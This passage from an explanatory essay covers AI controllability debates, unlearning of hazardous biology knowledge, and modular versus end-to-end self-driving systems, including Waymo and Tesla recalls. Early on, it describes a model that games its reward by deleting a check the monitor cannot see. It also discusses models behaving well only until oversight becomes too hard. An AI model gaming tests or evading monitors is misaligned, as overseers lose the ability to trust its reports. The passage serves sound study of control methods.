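On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a test of general knowledge by less than 3. Jin and colleagues then measured how much of the hazardous knowledge came back during ordinary fine-tuning.

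| Method | Hazardous biology score before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |

The original model scored 83.2 percent, so fine-tuning almost completely reversed the effect of RMU but left most of REX's effect in place. But in REX the developer reattaches the copies for this fine-tuning and removes them again before release, so the 42.8 percent may not reliably indicate what outsiders could recover by training the released model directly.

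### The argument from adjustable weights

Pope and Belrose argue that developers can control a network without understanding it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers can read and adjust every weight.
2. Gradient descent finds the adjustments that produce the behaviour they want.
3. A developer who can produce the behaviour they want has control.

The passages that Byrnes quotes compare changing an AI system's behavior with bringing up children. Parents can't adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and the child may do the opposite of what they want. A developer can adjust the connections in a model, and can also reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly.

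Shilov and colleagues used removable modules to take out most of a model's knowledge of biology without finding out how the network represented it. To do this, they needed access to the model's weights and a set of labels.

Premise 2 is weaker because gradient descent improves a score, and the score covers only what someone measures. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on a number game in which it had to reach a target using each of several given numbers once. The model returned its solution and a program to check it, and got full reward if the two agreed. It could cheat by returning a program that accepted anything, or by deleting the check that each number appears only once.

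The researchers used a monitor that could detect only the first kind of cheating. When they penalised what it detected, the model stopped returning programs that accepted anything, but it learned to delete the check, which it did in about 26 percent of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

A related worry is that a model might secretly plan to harm people. Pope and Belrose say gradient descent would act on the plan despite its secrecy and make it less likely, because training could use the same circuitry to improve performance. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose asks why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to remove every secret desire.

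The reply may work for a plan that contributes nothing to the score, but not for the cheating in Ward and colleagues' experiment. That cheating raised the score, so gradient descent strengthened it.

Ward and colleagues' solution was to use the monitor to decide which weights to train, instead of using it to penalize the model. They added two small sets of weights to the model. When the monitor detected cheating, training changed only the first set, and otherwise it changed both. Deleting the first set after training reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, including the kind the monitor couldn't detect. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The method required additional tasks on which cheating was impossible, which a developer may not have for every job. But it is another case in which developers controlled a model through access to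 its weights, without understanding them well.

Premise 3 leaves out whether a developer who gets the behaviour it wants also knows what else has changed and can reverse the consequences. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* raises the problem of reversibility for AI powerful enough to kill people. If the first attempt to control such an AI fails, nobody will be left to give it negative feedback and retrain it. This objection hardly applies to claims assistants, because an insurer can roll back a bad update and pay the customers it wrongly refused.

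Pope and Belrose also claim that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so the process could continue to very high levels of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Byrnes's post, accepted this if each generation can make sure the next one has the intended aims. He did not think the claim clearly followed if each generation can only prevent the next from causing a catastrophe, by monitoring it and limiting what it does. The later systems might then all behave well only until their work became too hard for people to check.

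### Systems that keep learning

The experiments described so far rely on the weights staying fixed after release. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain, which changes its own connections as it solves a problem. Anything such a system does after a test changes it, so it is no longer quite the system that the developer tested. Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to say that their essay wouldn't apply to this kind of AI.

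Belrose disagreed, saying that developers can include the learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn in different surroundings and seeing what happens. This kind of learning is known to be less stable, but the instability damages a system's abilities as well as its aims. Critics would therefore need a specific reason to expect it to damage the aims more, and in ways that developers wouldn't notice.

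Kaj Sotala also thought Byrnes had overstated the problem. He argued that if researchers had spent a year observing a person's mind and resetting their memory between experiments, the findings wouldn't become useless once the person read one newspaper. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper, but said a better comparison would be to ask whether a person's values can change over years. He expects companies to want a capable generalist that learns each job as it goes, much as a start-up founder does, because nobody could train a specialist in advance for every combination of skills.

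Belrose's proposal works best when the model learns for a short time and the developer can simulate the conditions it learns in. If version A adjusted its weights after each complaint, the insurer could replay a month of old complaints and then test whether the model still accepted 20-day-old claims. New complaints could change the model again, so the insurer would have to repeat the test for as long as the model kept learning. In version B, the insurer could let the document reader learn from its mistakes while the rule kept the deadline at 30 days.

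## Self-driving cars built both ways

Companies have built self-driving cars both as chains of separate parts and as single trained networks. A self-driving car has to choose its speed and direction many times a second, and some of its mistakes kill people. A claims assistant, by contrast, can pass a doubtful case to a clerk, and an insurer can later pay a customer it wrongly refused.

### From the sensors to the wheels

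*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a modular driving system into five steps. Suppose the car is behind a cyclist approaching a parked van.

1. Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, record the scene.
2. Perception: trained models find the cyclist and the van, and give each a box, a label and a position.
3. Prediction: another model estimates that the cyclist will swing out to pass the van.
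4. Planning: the planner chooses a path and a speed that leave her enough room.
5. Control: the last part turns the path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

An end-to-end network goes from sensor data to driving commands without these hand-defined steps. An early example, ALVINN (1989), took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Current networks are much larger, but many developers still train them by imitation, adjusting the weights until the output is close to what a human driver did.

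Developers can also mix the two designs. They can train several connected parts together by gradient descent to improve the driving, and also train some of those parts to output objects and lanes in a form people can read. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system. Its parts pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance, along with structured data about objects and the layout of the road. This resembles a concept bottleneck with a second channel around it. An engineer can read the list of objects, but the planner may also have used information from the embeddings, so the list may not fully explain what the car did.

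### The companies' reasons

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying that the company used to take a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". It dropped that approach because "codifying human values was really difficult". Driving involves many small judgements, such as whether to cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, and Tesla prefers its system to learn them from human drivers. Teslarati, a news site, reports Elluswamy's example that a car has to judge whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put. He also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined", in a passage reproduced by the blogger qwagrox.

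Wayve, a British company, trains one model to handle the entire driving task. Wayve argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, says its mixed design has significant benefits over both pure approaches. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said, adding that a car can't refresh the page and try again. Waymo's cars also have a separate safety validator, similar to the guards described earlier, that checks the driving model's output. Bengravell's *Waymo AI* says the validator is presumably not a learned model.

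Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, has argued that an end-to-end approach is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-driving. It calls its design a compound AI system. The forum post *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* explains that Mobileye kept its separate modules but rebuilt some with end-to-end learning. Ordinary code still connects the modules and can restrict what they do.

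By late 2026, the designs had moved closer together. Waymo trains its parts jointly, Mobileye has end-to-end networks inside its modules, and Tesla has built tools to make its network easier to interpret and test. Waymo (2026) describes a fast system for immediate control combined with a slower model that reasons about unusual scenes. Motional, another developer, worked with researchers at MIT on a way to explain a black-box planner in terms of named concepts, so that the person behind the wheel can better anticipate its mistakes. The companies still disagree about how much of the system between the sensors and the wheels a developer should specify by hand.

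### How many examples each design needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more training examples than one made of meaningful parts. Both worked at Mobileye, which sold systems made of such parts.

Checking that a system fails in at most a share ε of cases takes on the order of 1/ε examples, as with the rule of three. Training such a system is expected to take several orders of magnitude more examples than checking it.

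Now suppose that a certain kind of crash happens only when three events coincide. The camera misses a vehicle (*z*₁), the radar misses it too (*z*₂), and the vehicle is in a dangerous position (*z*₃). If the events are nearly independent, then

P(crash) ≤ *c*³ × P(*z*₁) × P(*z*₂) × P(*z*₃),

where *c* limits how much more likely each event becomes when the earlier ones have happened. If *c* is 1.1 and each event has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, the probability of a crash is at most about 1.3 in a billion. By the paper's formula, about 16,000 examples in which none of the three events occurs are enough to establish this with 95 percent confidence. A developer who can observe only crashes would need more than two billion examples without one. A fourth event of the same kind would multiply the second number by about 900 and barely change the first.

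The result depends heavily on the sensors failing almost independently. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend this assumption by arguing that a vehicle in a dangerous position is usually close, and so easier to detect. A camera and a radar that each miss a vehicle 1 time in 1,000 would both miss it once in a million if their failures were independent. But ice that covers both sensors in 1 of every 100,000 moments would make joint misses at least ten times as common. Measuring *c* directly requires data on joint failures, which are rare. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to programs that vote.

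For the whole car, the paper adds up each part's probability of failure, doubles the sum, and adds the chance that the car fails even though every part works. It assumes that this last chance is close to zero and gives a burst tyre as an example. But this chance also includes failures caused by correct parts that fit together badly, like the departure and arrival delays in version B of the claims assistant.

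Supporters of end-to-end learning mainly reply that interfaces between modules discard information. Kapse notes that perception modules typically output only a box and a label, and omit context that could improve later decisions. A box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't show that the pedestrian is looking at her phone. If the planner needs to know this, improving each module separately won't help, whereas an end-to-end network can learn to keep whatever information improves the driving.

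Later papers find a smaller gap in a related problem. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reach an answer by repeating one learned step *T* times. The number of training examples needed doesn't depend on *T* if the data shows every step, and grows at most in proportion to *T* if the data shows only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which end-to-end learning needs no examples, because every possible version of the step leads to the same final answers. These results don't apply directly to cars, whose parts do different jobs, but they suggest that the exponential gap comes from the assumption about rare, nearly independent events rather than from end-to-end learning in general. A developer could use the same assumption for a jointly trained network if people can observe the events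 inside it.

### Roads, simulators and recordings

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars are no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 percent would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because it requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

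Waymo has a much larger fleet. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It has since passed 200 million. But those miles cover many versions of the software. One version, which Waymo later recalled, was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would show only that the version's death rate was below about 17 times the human average.

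This arithmetic is the same for both designs. Other tests depend more on how the developer built the car.

| Test | Modular chain | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A list of imaginary objects is enough to test the planner | The simulator has to produce realistic data for every sensor |
| Replay of a recorded drive | Engineers can see which part's output changed | Engineers can see whether the steering or speed changed |
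| Perception alone | Engineers compare the detected objects with labels | Engineers can do this only if the network also reports objects |

As with recordings of coding agents, replay is reliable only until the new software makes a different choice.

Simulators avoid this problem if they are realistic enough. Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving from the same underlying model, so an improvement to that model can benefit all three, but a mistake in it could also affect them all. If the shared model misinterpreted a school bus's stop arm, for example, the car might drive past the bus in a simulation and the critic might score the driving as correct.

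### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to an August 20 software release that changed how its cars predict other road users' behavior. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus, and the car moved off.

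The older feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the release. This is another case of entanglement, and testing only the predictions could easily have missed it.

The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and identified the cause in October. By November 17, the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the update but doesn't describe the tests.

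Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Investigators could find this mistake easily because the question and answer were in plain English. Updating the car's priorities would not have prevented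 it.

In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. This is limited evidence against the update, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year had passed since the repair. A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents isn't public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

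Two other Waymo recalls show how readable parts can narrow the search for a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected flooded lanes on faster roads but sometimes slowed down without stopping, so the fault was probably in the response rather than the detection. The cause is less clear in a June recall over motorway construction zones, which NHTSA (2026) attributes to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

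### Tesla, red lights and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a driver to watch the road at all times. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 reported incidents in which cars using FSD allegedly ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*). The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

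Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but NHTSA's summary doesn't describe the change or how anyone checked it. A repair that works in Joppa may not work at other intersections.

Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong signal. If a modular car ran a red light, a red signal on its screen would suggest a fault in the planner, and a green one would suggest a fault in perception. In an end-to-end car, the display and the driving commands may come from partly separate calculations, so the screen can suggest the cause of the error but not establish it.

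Finding all the relevant cases was also hard. Tesla told NHTSA (2026) in January that searching its records for words that describe traffic violations returned many unrelated items. At that point, 8,313 records still needed manual review.

Another investigation concerns a function that engineers can test by itself. In 2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added a system to detect when poor visibility was impairing the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the detection system either missed the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact.

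Tesla began developing an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. The company's analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Checking a repair against past crashes is sensible, and the result suggests that this update wouldn't have been enough.

NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and sent Tesla a long list of questions in July. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how often the detector was right and wrong, what threshold triggers it, and how many of its training and test examples show fog, glare or dust. It also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", a term the company often uses when measuring the detector's performance. These questions have clear answers because the detector's task is narrow, even though the driving network's task is much broader. A tester could ask similar questions about version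 B's document reader.

These investigations give only limited evidence about end-to-end driving. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla widely released its end-to-end software in 2024. The Tesla investigations are also still open, and Tesla's engineers may know more about the causes than the published documents show. Waymo's recall report, by contrast, had to describe a defect the company had already found.

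### Comparing crash rates

Crash rates are a poor way to compare the designs because the companies' cars differ in many other ways. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while an FSD driver can prevent a crash or fail to intervene in time. Waymo uses several kinds of sensor, and FSD relies on cameras. If an FSD car crashes in glare, the lack of radar may matter more than the end-to-end network. One of the documents that Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The cars also drive on different roads, and Waymo's can request help from remote workers.

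The public data is incomplete too. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions in federal records limit what people can learn about these crashes. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and said Tesla appeared to have used misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD.

To isolate the effect of the design, a company would have to build both systems with the same sensors and training data, then test them on the same roads with the same supervision. Tesla came fairly close when it replaced its older software with an end-to-end network in cars that customers already owned. But the training data probably changed too, and drivers could intervene with either version, so a before-and-after comparison of crash rates would mix several effects.
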